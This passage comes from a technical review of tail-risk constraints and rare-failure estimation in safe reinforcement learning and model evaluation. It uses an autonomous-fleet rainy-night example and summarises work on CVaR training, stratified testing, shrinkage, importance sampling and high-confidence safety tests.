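Episode-CVaR is more useful when costs are graded. Suppose the fleet recorded how many seconds each vehicle spent too close to others, and this was about 30 on every rainy night and about 1 on every other trip. The worst 2% of episodes would be the rainy nights, and both measures would be about 30, even if nobody had recorded the weather. This works only if α is smaller than the share of episodes with any cost. Otherwise the value at risk is zero and episode-CVaR is again the mean divided by α. The more an episode's cost depends on luck rather than on its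 context, the more the two measures differ.

Context-CVaR also depends on how contexts are defined. If contexts are so narrow that each one fixes the outcome of its episodes, context-CVaR and episode-CVaR are the same. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, each image can be treated as its own context. A single classifier that is right 90% of the time is always wrong on the same tenth of images, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1. Suppose instead that one of five such classifiers is picked at random for each image, and that at least four of the five are right on every image. The average accuracy is still 90%, but no image has more than a 20% chance of an error, and the CVaR of those chances is 0.2.

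### Protection against a different mix of contexts

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, arrive at context-CVaR by assuming that the data mix several unlabelled groups. They look for the highest average loss in any group that makes up at least a share α of the data, and prove that it equals the CVaR of the conditional loss. The worst group consists of the contexts with the highest conditional loss, added in descending order until they fill a share α.

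Their argument also explains why ranking single examples can mislead. A group chosen for its high observed loss may have that loss only by chance, and training a model to protect the group then fits the model to noise. In their tests, which included predicting wine quality and re-offending, models trained with an approximation to the context version did well on difficult groups that were not identified in training.

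A group with share α can contain any one context at up to 1/α times its usual frequency. Context-CVaR is therefore also the highest average cost under any new mix in which no context becomes more than 1/α times as common. In the wet season described earlier, rainy nights rise from 2% to 10% of episodes, a factor of five, which corresponds to α = 0.2. For the trained policy,

context-CVaR = (0.02 × 0.0275 + 0.18 × 0.0005) / 0.2 = 0.0032.

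The wet-season average was 0.00316, just below this bound. The mix that reaches the bound has 10% rainy nights, 90% days and no dry nights. An operator who expects the weather to vary by up to a factor of five, but can't predict how, could limit context-CVaR at α = 0.2 to the highest average acceptable in a bad season.

Reweighting can't add a context that never occurred, so the bound doesn't cover snow if the fleet has never driven in it. The bound also assumes that costs within a given context stay the same. Duchi and colleagues warn that this may be too optimistic when groups differ in an unmeasured factor, such as income or location when predicting re-offending. For the fleet, that factor could be how hard it rains.

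### Choosing the tail share

If α is no larger than the share of the smallest context, context-CVaR equals the worst conditional cost, and limiting it is the same as setting a common cap. In the fleet this holds up to α = 0.02. With a larger α, safer contexts dilute the worst one. Here is what the most profitable policy does when the fleet keeps its average budget of 0.001 and also limits context-CVaR to 0.005:

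| Tail share α | Failure rate on rainy nights | Dry nights | Average | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.00095 | 0.9567 |
| 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.00095 | 0.9567 |
| 0.07 | 0.0163 | 0.0005 | 0.00082 | 0.9582 |
| 0.10 | 0.023 | 0.0005 | 0.00095 | 0.9807 |
| 0.12 or more | 0.0275 | 0 | 0.00100 | 0.9917 |

At α = 0.10, the worst tenth consists of all the rainy nights plus another 8% of episodes with a failure rate of 0.0005. The average failure rate in this tenth is (0.02 × 0.023 + 0.08 × 0.0005) / 0.10 = 0.005, so the policy complies, although it fails on one rainy night in 43. At α = 0.12 and above, the limit has no effect.

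The failure rate on rainy nights jumps between α = 0.06 and 0.07. Just below α = 0.068, allowance under the limit yields more reward on dry nights, so the failure rate stays at 0.005 in both night-time contexts. Just above 0.068, it yields more reward on rainy nights, and the policy moves nearly all of it there. So a small change in α can more than triple the failure rate on rainy nights while the measured context-CVaR stays at 0.005.

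Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, suggest setting α to the share of the smallest group that the operator wants to protect. Their example is a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. To protect patients aged 50 or over of every race, they set α to the share of the smallest of those groups, which is 5%. The guarantee then covers every other group of at least that size, including combinations of attributes that nobody thought to list. This matters here because the model's error varies much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone.

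Li and colleagues also reverse the calculation. The operator fixes the highest acceptable cost and finds the smallest α at which context-CVaR stays within it. For the trained fleet and an acceptable rate of 0.005, that α is 0.12, so any group that makes up at least 12% of episodes is safe enough on average, but smaller groups may not be. The capped policy meets the same limit at every α. The smallest α is easy to explain to non-engineers, and finding it doesn't require agreeing on a value of α first.

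Machine learning practitioners often tune α like any other setting, as Liu and colleagues did when they compared their two-stage method with CVaR training over individual examples. They note that the worst loss over groups of size α bounds the loss of the worst real group when α is close to that group's share, but they found that CVaR training did substantially worse than their method on the worst groups. Tuning α for a good result is reasonable in training, but if someone must certify a limit, α should be chosen based on the people the limit is meant to protect.

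### A critic that predicts quantiles

To limit episode-CVaR during training, an algorithm needs to know the spread of future costs as well as their mean. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, use a *quantile critic*, a network that takes a state, an action and a fraction τ, and predicts the level below which the future cost falls with probability τ. Training repeats these steps:

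1. The policy acts, and the algorithm stores each step. When an episode ends, its total cost joins a list of recent episode costs.
2. For a stored step, the algorithm draws two random fractions, τ and τ′. It compares the critic's τ-quantile with a target: the cost just incurred plus the discounted τ′-quantile predicted for the next step.
3. It corrects the critic, weighting the error by τ if the prediction was too low and by 1 − τ if it was too high. At τ = 0.9 a low prediction counts nine times as much as a high one, which pushes the prediction up to the level that 90% of outcomes stay below.
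4. It averages several predicted quantiles with τ between 1 − α and 1. This is the estimated CVaR of taking that action in that state.
5. It adjusts the policy to increase predicted reward minus λ times the estimated CVaR, with a bonus for varied behaviour.
6. It calculates the CVaR of the recent episode costs and raises λ if that exceeds the limit, or lowers it if not.

An earlier method, WCSAC, updated λ from the critic's own estimate, so a critic that underestimated the tail also kept the penalty low. Step 6 avoids this by using real episode costs, but it doesn't fix the blind spots described earlier, where the critic predicts no danger.

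Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated CVaR is at most δ/√α, where δ is the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles. This bound is about 3.2δ at α = 0.1 and 10δ at α = 0.01. They compare it with a limit of 25 on mean cost, which still allows a CVaR of up to 250 at α = 0.1, even with a perfect critic.

In the fleet, this algorithm would lead back to the policy that caused the trouble. At α = 0.02, a fast trip has an estimated CVaR of 0.025 by day, 0.5 on a dry night and 1 on a rainy night. The rainy figure would be 0.03 / 0.02 = 1.5, but the CVaR of a 0/1 cost can't exceed 1. Fast driving stops being worthwhile at λ = 40 by day, 2 on dry nights and 5 on rainy nights. With an episode-CVaR limit of 0.05, λ settles at 5, and the fleet again drives fast by day and on eleven of twelve rainy nights. The cap of 1 even slightly favours the most dangerous conditions,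 because a trip that failed half the time would carry the same penalty as one that fails 3% of the time.

On ten simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25, the method had the lowest cost in seven, and its returns were competitive. Training with a smaller α also reduced the average cost. No method tested met the limit of 0.1 in a driving simulator. However, the main results are mean costs, so they don't establish whether the worst episodes stayed within the limit.

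### Safe on average, unsafe in the tail

Tetteh and Fleming measured those worst episodes directly. They tested policies trained with five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, in which a simulated robot must reach goals or press buttons without entering hazards. They ran each policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and always used the policy's average action. They called a policy *tail-safe* if the average cost of its ten highest-cost episodes was no more than the budget of 25.

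| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
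| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |

None of the policies was safe in the tail of the cost distribution. But eight of the nine rows also exceed the budget on average, so reporting the average cost would have been enough to reveal those failures. Only constrained policy optimization (CPO) met the average budget while being unsafe in the tail, as the paper's title describes, and it achieved little of the task.

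The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes (the CVaR) can be at most ten times the overall mean, and it reaches that limit only if all the other episodes have zero cost. For CPO the ratio is about 7, so the worst tenth of episodes accounted for nearly three quarters of the total cost. On another task, PointPush1, a policy had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204, so practically all of its cost fell in a tenth of its episodes. The reported ratio of 10.2 exceeds the maximum only because of rounding.

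Tetteh and Fleming then tried to fix the problem with four families of stricter constraint, in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

- *Feasibility gating* (13 runs) predicts whether a violation lies ahead. In one version, the policy pursues reward where it predicts safety and otherwise only reduces danger.
- *Budget as state* (4 runs) tells the policy how much of the episode's budget remains and replaces the reward with a penalty once it is spent.
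- *Tail-driven multipliers* (12 runs) keep an ordinary cost critic but update λ from the tail of the ten latest episodes. When the measure is CVaR at α = 0.1, that means the single worst of the ten.
- *Quantile critics* (9 runs) estimate the tail for each state and action, much as Keswani and colleagues do.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty grew, the robots stopped doing the task and their return fell towards zero, but the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. On PointButton1, it was between 200 and 420 for the two families tested there.

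Tetteh and Fleming got a different result on speed-limited running and walking tasks, where they used a controller they call OQ-SAC, adapted from *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It has three quantile critics for cost and penalises the average of their top quarter of quantiles. While collecting data, it shifts its actions towards those that might be both rewarding and safe. Tetteh and Fleming fixed the multiplier by hand for each task.

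| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC worst tenth | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on the first three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d, where the fifth reached 28.3. Neither OQ-SAC nor the two standard algorithms compared with it were ever tail-safe on four navigation tasks.

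OQ-SAC's safety did not come from its tail penalty. A version that penalised the mean cost instead was just as safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and on Hopper it earned more reward (1,246 against 877). Tetteh and Fleming also got tail-safe policies from ordinary algorithms by training them with a mean budget of 5 or 10 instead of 25, although with only one run per setting. This is partly arithmetic, because if a policy's mean cost is at most 2.5, the worst tenth of its costs can average at most 25.

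Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail can be controlled when the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. With OQ-SAC, 100% of episodes in one HalfCheetah evaluation and 99.5% on Walker2d were within budget, with high returns. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were safe and had a high return. They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With two hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget, but the worst tenth averaged 116 and the robot earned nothing, so the share of safe episodes doesn't show how costly the others are.

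This explanation is tentative. Every task with a controllable tail involved running or walking, and every failure involved navigation, so some other difference between the two groups of tasks could be responsible. The hazard comparison used one training run per setting, most other results used three, and each CVaR estimate is based on ten episodes.

The study also measures cost by episode rather than by named context. Much of the variation probably comes from the layouts, since the policy did not act at random, but Tetteh and Fleming did not group the layouts or look for what the bad ones had in common. An operator would learn that one episode in ten has a very high safety cost, but not when to expect one.

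### Limiting value at risk

A limit on value at risk allows at most a share α of episodes to cost more than a level ℓ. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) look for a way to train under such a limit when α is small. Counting the episodes above ℓ gives a very noisy signal because there are so few of them. A CVaR limit at the same α and ℓ is stricter, so meeting it would guarantee the value-at-risk limit, but its estimate also depends on a few tail episodes. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that gradients estimated from the tail can become noisier in proportion to 1/α.

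Tangri and Calliess's method, Canary, uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost over all episodes. Cantelli's inequality gives the highest probability of exceeding ℓ that any distribution with that mean and deviation could have. Keeping this probability at or below α requires

(1/α − 1) × σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)², with μ ≤ ℓ.

At α = 0.02, the mean must stay at least seven standard deviations below the limit. This margin is wide, but one based on a normal distribution would be far too lenient. On two of the test tasks, a normal distribution with the measured mean and standard deviation understated the true probability of exceeding the limit by a factor of 30,000 or more.

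With α = 0.02 and 30 runs per task, Canary had the lowest rate of episodes above the limit on all three tasks. On a walking task with a limited battery, the rate was 0.2% and every run complied. On a navigation task and a slippery grid, 87% of runs complied. With the best CVaR-based method, 87% of runs complied in navigation, 53% on the grid and none on the walking task. Canary earned less reward than that method on all three tasks (81 against 123 in walking). Its wide margin rules out many policies that would meet the limit.

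Canary's estimates stay stable only if a fair share of episodes has some cost, and failures in one trip per thousand are too rare. The method also wouldn't treat rainy nights differently, because a limit on value at risk is an average budget on a cost of 1 for each episode whose original cost exceeds ℓ. In a context that makes up a share p of episodes, the fraction exceeding ℓ can therefore be as high as α/p. At α = 0.02, the fleet could exceed ℓ on every rainy night and still comply.

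### Why one policy cannot serve every tail share

Researchers once thought that an operator who was unsure about α could train one policy and choose α later. This is difficult because the right amount of caution mid-episode depends on what has already happened, since a bad start makes the episode more likely to belong to the tail. A method from 2015 handled this by tracking a *risk level* alongside the state. The level starts at α and changes after each step, and the policy's next action depends on both the level and the state. The algorithm can then work backwards one step at a time, as in *dynamic programming*.

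In 2023, other researchers found examples where this method returned the wrong policy. Godbout and Durand (2025) explain why in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. In the example they analyse, the episode begins with an even chance of entering either of two states, and the policy has a choice only in the first. With α = 0.5, the method assigns the first state a risk level of 0.5, and the policy acts on that level. But under this policy, the worst half of outcomes consists entirely of episodes that pass through the first state, so the correct level would be 1. At that level, the policy would have acted differently. Because no level fits both the policy and its true tail, the method evaluates the policy incorrectly. Godbout and Durand prove that the calculated tail is never worse than the real one and can be better.

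They also prove that no algorithm of this type works in general. In the same example, the best action in the first state differs for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but the risk level on arrival is 0.5 in all three cases, so a policy based only on the state and the risk level can't choose three different actions. They advise training a separate policy for each α of interest. The evaluation error doesn't arise for policies that ignore the risk level, or when researchers measure a finished policy's CVaR from complete episodes, as Tetteh and Fleming did.

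### Training on the worst contexts

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) studies context-CVaR in meta-learning, with tasks as the contexts. The method maximises the average reward over the worst share α of tasks instead of limiting a cost, but the tail is defined in the same way.

Most modern algorithms reduce noise by comparing each outcome with a critic's prediction. Under episode-CVaR, this can bias the training signal so badly that it points the wrong way. Updating the policy changes how likely the tail episodes are, so some episodes enter or leave the tail, and an ordinary critic does not account for that. Greenberg and colleagues prove that context-CVaR removes this bias if rewards vary continuously, because the policy does not affect how often each task occurs.

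The simplest version runs a batch of tasks, keeps the fraction α with the worst results and trains only on those. At α = 0.05, it discards 95% of the data. It failed to learn in every test with a simulated running robot. When body mass varied between tasks, its return on the worst 5% was 38, compared with 1,072 for ordinary training. Greenberg and colleagues judged each task by a single trial of two episodes, so some tasks probably ended up in the worst 5% by chance, which may have contributed to the failure.

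Their better method, RoML, shifts the tasks it generates towards those with low returns after each batch. It uses the original task frequencies to track where the worst share α begins. On the same robot it reached 1,259. It improved the worst-5% return in all 18 comparisons with ordinary training, although some gains were negligible, such as from 1,140 to 1,141.

In one test, which resembles the fleet's situation, a simulated agent can take a short route over an exposed bridge that rain makes slippery, or a longer, safer route. The agent isn't told how hard it is raining. Agents trained the ordinary way learned to use the bridge and occasionally fell off. Agents trained with either context-CVaR method at α = 0.01 learned to take the longer route. Those trained with RoML learned this faster, and their average return remained competitive.

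RoML requires control over the training conditions and a known distribution of tasks. It also searches only within a family of distributions that the engineer has chosen. If each distribution in that family has a single peak, RoML can concentrate on heavy rain or on dense fog, but not on both when they lie far apart. When there are only a few named conditions, it is simpler to schedule each one directly. RoML is more useful when conditions vary continuously, as rainfall does.

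## Measuring failure rates in rare conditions

The operator of a real fleet has to estimate the failure rate on rainy nights, 0.0275 in this example, from test episodes. Because both failures and rainy nights are rare, a test programme can easily record only a handful of rainy-night failures, or none.

### Bounds from tests without failures

Suppose a policy completes n test episodes without failing. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

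p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call the approximation the *rule of three*. Regulators require it in drug safety when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as one age group. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* prefers the exact formula because using an error rate other than 5% only requires replacing 0.05 with a different number.

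To show that the failure rate on rainy nights is at most 0.5%, an operator needs 598 rainy-night episodes without a failure. Rainy nights make up 2% of episodes, so an operator who tests episodes as they come needs about 29,900 of them. Showing that the average failure rate is within the budget of 0.001 takes only 2,995 episodes without a failure. About 60 of those would be rainy nights, enough to show that the rainy-night failure rate is at most 4.9%, which is barely below the 5% ceiling (d/p) that the budget alone implies.

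A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass. A policy with a true rate of 0.005 passes 5% of the time, as intended, but a policy with a rate of 0.001 passes only 55% of the time. A fleet trained under a cap of 0.005 tends to end up with a rate close to the cap, so it will nearly always fail a test of whether its rate is below 0.005. The operator can train to a tighter cap or plan a longer test. A test that allows one failure needs 947 rainy nights, and the policy with a rate of 0.001 passes it 76% of the time.

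The operator has to fix both numbers in advance. If the operator starts again after each failed test, a policy with a failure rate of 0.005 has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

The formula also assumes that episodes are independent. If all 598 trips take place in the same storm, they provide little evidence about other storms. Strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever the driving software changes, unless the operator can show that the change doesn't affect driving in the rain.

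Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, estimated that proving autonomous vehicles safe by test driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Waymo's 271 million miles are now within that range, but a condition present in 2% of those miles would account for only about 5 million of them.

### Sampling rare conditions on purpose

In *stratified sampling*, the operator decides how many episodes to test in each stratum. To test rainy nights, the operator could send vehicles wherever rain is forecast or wet a test track. It can then check that stratum with 598 rainy nights, without testing in other conditions.

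The raw average of such a sample is meaningless, because it reflects the test plan. Suppose the operator tests 2,000 episodes in each of the fleet's three contexts and sees one failure by day, none on dry nights and 55 on rainy nights. The raw failure rate is 56 / 6,000 = 0.0093, more than nine times the budget. To recover the average in use, the operator weights each stratum's rate by its share of real episodes:

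0.90 × 0.0005 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.0275 = 0.001.

The shares come from operating records, and any error in them carries over to the average. Here is how precise 6,000 test episodes would be under each plan, given the trained policy's true rates:

| Test plan | Rainy nights tested | Standard error of rainy-night rate | Standard error of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes as they come | 120 | 0.0149 | 0.00041 |
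| 2,000 in each context | 2,000 | 0.0037 | 0.00046 |

The equal split makes the rainy-night estimate four times as precise. It makes the estimate of the average slightly less precise, because fewer tests cover daytime driving, where nearly half the failures occur.

### Testing many strata at once

A 95% upper bound is too low up to 5% of the time. With 50 independent strata and a separate bound for each, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted error by the number of strata. This lowers the permitted error for each stratum from 0.05 to 0.001 and raises the number of failure-free episodes required from 598 to 1,379. The requirement grows slowly as strata are added, reaching 1,976 episodes per stratum with 1,000 strata.

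The operator needs this correction to rely on all 50 bounds at once, for example to open service separately in each stratum that passes. The correction is unnecessary if the fleet may operate only when every stratum passes, because a fleet with a dangerous stratum could then operate only if that stratum passed its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other strata there are.

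That rule can easily reject good systems, though. A fleet with a failure rate of 0.0001 in every stratum, a fiftieth of the limit, has only a 5% chance of completing all 50 tests without a failure.

Picking the worst result causes a different error. Suppose 50 strata all have a true failure rate of 0.5%, and the operator tests 200 episodes in each. About 18 strata will show no failures, and there is a roughly 60% chance that at least one will show four or more, an observed rate of 2% or higher. An engineer who investigates the stratum with the highest observed rate may be studying noise. Retesting that stratum with new episodes gives an unbiased estimate, because the new results were not used to select it.

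### Borrowing data from other strata

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) observes that evaluators often drop subgroups with too little data or merge them into a category such as "other". A *hierarchical model* keeps every subgroup. It assumes that the subgroups are somewhat alike and pulls each estimate towards the overall average, most strongly where data are scarce. This adjustment, called *shrinkage*, corrects much of the exaggeration in the worst-looking result.

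Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, compared methods for estimating treatment effects in simulated drug trials, each with 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups. In one scenario, the drug had no effect in a subgroup containing 30% of the patients and helped in the others. When each subgroup's effect was estimated separately, that subgroup looked worst in only 51% of trials. Whichever subgroup looked worst, its estimated hazard ratio (the rate of bad outcomes relative to the control treatment) was typically about a third too high, and its 95% interval contained the true value 81% of the time.

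With shrinkage, the estimates identified the right subgroup in 63–67% of trials, and most of the exaggeration disappeared. But they now overstated the drug's effect in the subgroup where it did not work. The intervals for that subgroup contained the true effect in 73–93% of trials, depending on the model, compared with 95% for separate estimates. The figure was only 73–81% even for models with a prior designed to let a few large differences avoid shrinkage.

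Wolbers and colleagues also reanalysed a real lymphoma trial. Low-risk patients had only 40 of the trial's events. The separate estimate of their hazard ratio was 1.17 (interval 0.63 to 2.19), which suggests harm. Six shrinkage models gave estimates between 0.68 and 0.89, which all suggest benefit, and there isn't enough data to tell which is right.

In the fleet, a simple form of shrinkage would add m imaginary episodes that fail at the average rate:

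estimate = (failures + m × average rate) / (n + m).

Suppose 11 of 400 rainy nights end in failure, a rate of 0.0275. With m = 1,000 and an average rate of 0.001, the estimate is 12 / 1,400 = 0.0086, so the fleet appears to meet a cap of 0.01. A full model would estimate m from how much the strata differ. If 49 of 50 strata look alike, the estimated differences can be small, and the model can treat the fiftieth as noise. Assuming small differences is reasonable for most strata, but it hides the high failure rate in the one the operator is looking for.

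*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) adapted shrinkage to the evaluation of AI systems. It estimates results for one group partly from groups that share an attribute with it, so an estimate for women over 64 draws on results for all women and for everyone over 64. The method chooses how strongly these related results influence the estimate by minimising an estimate of its own error. On hospital records and census data, it was more accurate than the alternatives, with the largest gains in small groups. With added data from other users of the same model, its error for a typical US state was half that of separate estimates.

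Khodak and colleagues warn that the method biases results towards "less disparity" and could make a system look fairer than it is. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found a similar trade-off in school assessments: in very small groups, strong pooling made the intervals more reliable but made the estimates less accurate when the other groups differed from the target. An operator can reasonably use shrunken estimates to decide which strata to test next, but a limit for rainy nights still needs a bound calculated only from rainy-night data.

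### Making failures more common

Plain sampling gets expensive even within one stratum. Estimating a probability near 10^−r to within about 10% takes around 10^(r+2) samples, according to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). *Importance sampling* needs fewer. The engineer draws episodes from an altered distribution q in which failures are more common, then weights each one by how likely it was under the original distribution p:

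estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ w(x) × cost(x), with w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

Suppose a pedestrian steps out late on 1% of rainy trips, and half of those trips fail while all others succeed. The true failure rate is 0.005. An engineer runs 1,000 simulated trips and makes the pedestrian step out late on half of them, so each of those trips has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. If 250 trips fail, the estimate is 250 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.005, with a standard error of about 0.0003. Plain sampling would need about 66,000 trips for the same precision.

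Now suppose that standing water, a second cause of failure, covers the road on 0.4% of rainy trips. All of those trips fail, which raises the true rate to 0.009. The engineer doesn't know this, and the altered simulator produces standing water on only 0.01% of trips. In about nine tests out of ten, no such trip occurs, and the estimate stays near 0.005 with the same small standard error. In the tenth, a single flooded trip has a weight of 40 and raises the estimate to about 0.045. The estimates average out to the true rate, but almost every one is far too low or far too high.

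*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage". It estimates the probability that a language model's answer to one fixed prompt is a failure, and aims for an altered distribution that makes every kind of failure more likely by a similar factor. The ideal distribution can't be calculated without already knowing the failure probability, as *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) points out. Engineers therefore have to look for different kinds of failure before they trust the weights. The varied crashes that Warner and colleagues found in their truck simulation are useful for this.

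*Subset simulation* splits a rare failure into a chain of more common events. If one trip in ten comes within 5 metres of another vehicle, one in ten of those comes within 1 metre, and one in ten of those ends in a crash, then the crash rate is 0.001 per trip. The engineer estimates each fraction separately, starting new simulations from the most dangerous cases so far. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, reports that practitioners already use such techniques but find them hard to use when a scenario has many variables.

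### Simulated episodes and real ones

These estimates describe failure rates in the simulator. If wet surfaces are less slippery in simulation than in reality, running more simulations gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) corrects for this by running some trials both in simulation and in reality. The estimate is the average result over all simulations plus the average difference between real and simulated results in the paired trials. Its confidence interval is valid even if the simulator is poor, though a poorer simulator makes it wider.

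The team tested a robot arm that picks up household objects, using 60 paired trials and hundreds of extra simulations. When real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, the extra simulations narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16 and reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. At a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was about 20%. In a third setting, the correlation was close to zero and simulation did not help.

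Simulation is unlikely to reduce the number of real trials needed when the operator wants to show that failures are very rare. Suppose real and simulated rainy nights agree in all n paired trials. The operator can only bound the rate of disagreement at about 3/n, and any disagreement could be a real failure that the simulator missed. Without further assumptions, showing that the failure rate is at most 0.005 takes about 600 real rainy nights, even if a million simulated ones have no failures. Badithela and colleagues also bound the mean over all objects and starting positions, so an operator who cares about one condition has to collect paired trials in that condition.

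### Estimating the worst subpopulation

Counting failures by stratum works only for strata that someone has named. Li and colleagues provide an estimator for context-CVaR, the average cost in the worst share α of contexts, when many attributes describe each episode and no single combination has enough data. Nobody observes the conditional cost of a context directly, so the procedure has to predict it:

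1. Split the test episodes into several equal parts and set one aside.
2. On the other parts, train a model to predict an episode's cost from its attributes, such as rainfall, light and road type.
3. Use the predictions to find the cut-off above which the worst share α of episodes lies.
4. On the part set aside, average the predicted costs over the worst share α.
5. Correct the bias. Among the episodes above the cut-off, add up actual cost minus predicted cost, then divide by α times the number of episodes in that part. Add the result to the average from step 4.
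6. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the estimates.

For example, suppose α = 0.02 and the part set aside has 20,000 episodes, of which 400 are rainy nights with 11 failures. If the model correctly ranks rainy nights as the worst but predicts a failure rate of only 0.02 for them, step 4 gives 0.02. That rate implies 8 failures in 400 episodes, so the correction is (11 − 8) / (0.02 × 20,000) = 0.0075, and the total is 0.0275.

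The corrected estimate is essentially the observed failure rate among the episodes the model ranked worst. The correction can fix a wrong prediction for rainy nights, but not a wrong ranking. If the model wrongly ranks dry nights as worst, the estimate will be the failure rate on dry nights, which is too low. The corrected estimate also rests on 400 rainy nights, so its standard error is still about 0.008.

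Li and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the usual rate, even if the cost predictions improve more slowly. The proof assumes that predicted costs vary smoothly around the cut-off. For a fleet with three named contexts, counting failures in each one is simpler.

In a simulation in which the correct label flipped for 5% of examples, the estimate approached the true value as the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000. The team then compared four models that predict warfarin doses for 4,788 patients. A simple linear model did as well as the more complex ones even in the worst 5% of patients, but all four models had errors in that group of up to six times the average.

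The most persuasive experiment predicted later performance. Four models classified land use in satellite images with similar accuracy on images from 2013 or earlier. The average loss, a measure of error, favoured DenseNet IRM, while the worst-subpopulation estimate favoured CLIP WiSE-FT. Li and colleagues then tested all four on images from 2016–2018:

| Model | Average loss, earlier images | Accuracy, later images | Accuracy, later images from Africa | Loss, later images from Africa |
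|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

The model ranked best by the estimate was the one that held up best, even though the estimate used no later images. However, the comparison covered only four models, and other researchers had already found CLIP to be unusually robust.

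### High-confidence tests and what they cover

Some recent methods build a statistical test into training, so that a developer releases a model only if an upper bound on its cost is within the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply this to language models. They start from Safe RLHF, which limits the average of a learned harmfulness score, and proceed as follows:

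1. They divide the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. They train the model for helpfulness under a stricter limit: the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay within the threshold. This makes the model more likely to pass the later test.
3. They score the finished model's answers to the safety set and calculate an upper bound on the average cost, with a permitted error of δ.
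4. They return the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

With δ = 0.1, none of 30 trials with a small model produced an unsafe model. By the zero-failure formula, this gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the true failure rate, just under the 10% the method permits. Another experiment tested five thresholds, with one run each. The new method met all five, while the other method met only the three loosest.

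The guarantee concerns the expected cost over all prompts. Suppose answers have an average cost of −5 on 98% of prompts and 10 on the other 2%, perhaps from users in crisis. The overall average is −4.7, and with 4,000 test prompts the model would almost certainly pass a limit of zero. High confidence means that a pass is unlikely to be due to a lucky sample, but averaging across prompts can still hide high costs on a small share of them. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that the mix of prompts stays the same after release and acknowledge that harmful prompts may become more common.

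A developer could run the same test on each type of prompt, but would have to choose the bound carefully. The team's main version uses Student's t-test, which assumes that the average cost is normally distributed. That assumption can be badly wrong when failures are rare and scored as 0 or 1. If 100 rainy nights pass without a failure, the sample's standard deviation is zero and so is the t-test's upper bound, while the exact bound is 3%. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which would be valid because it requires only bounded costs. But showing that the failure rate is at most 0.005 would then take 59,915 failure-free rainy nights, compared with 598 using the exact bound.

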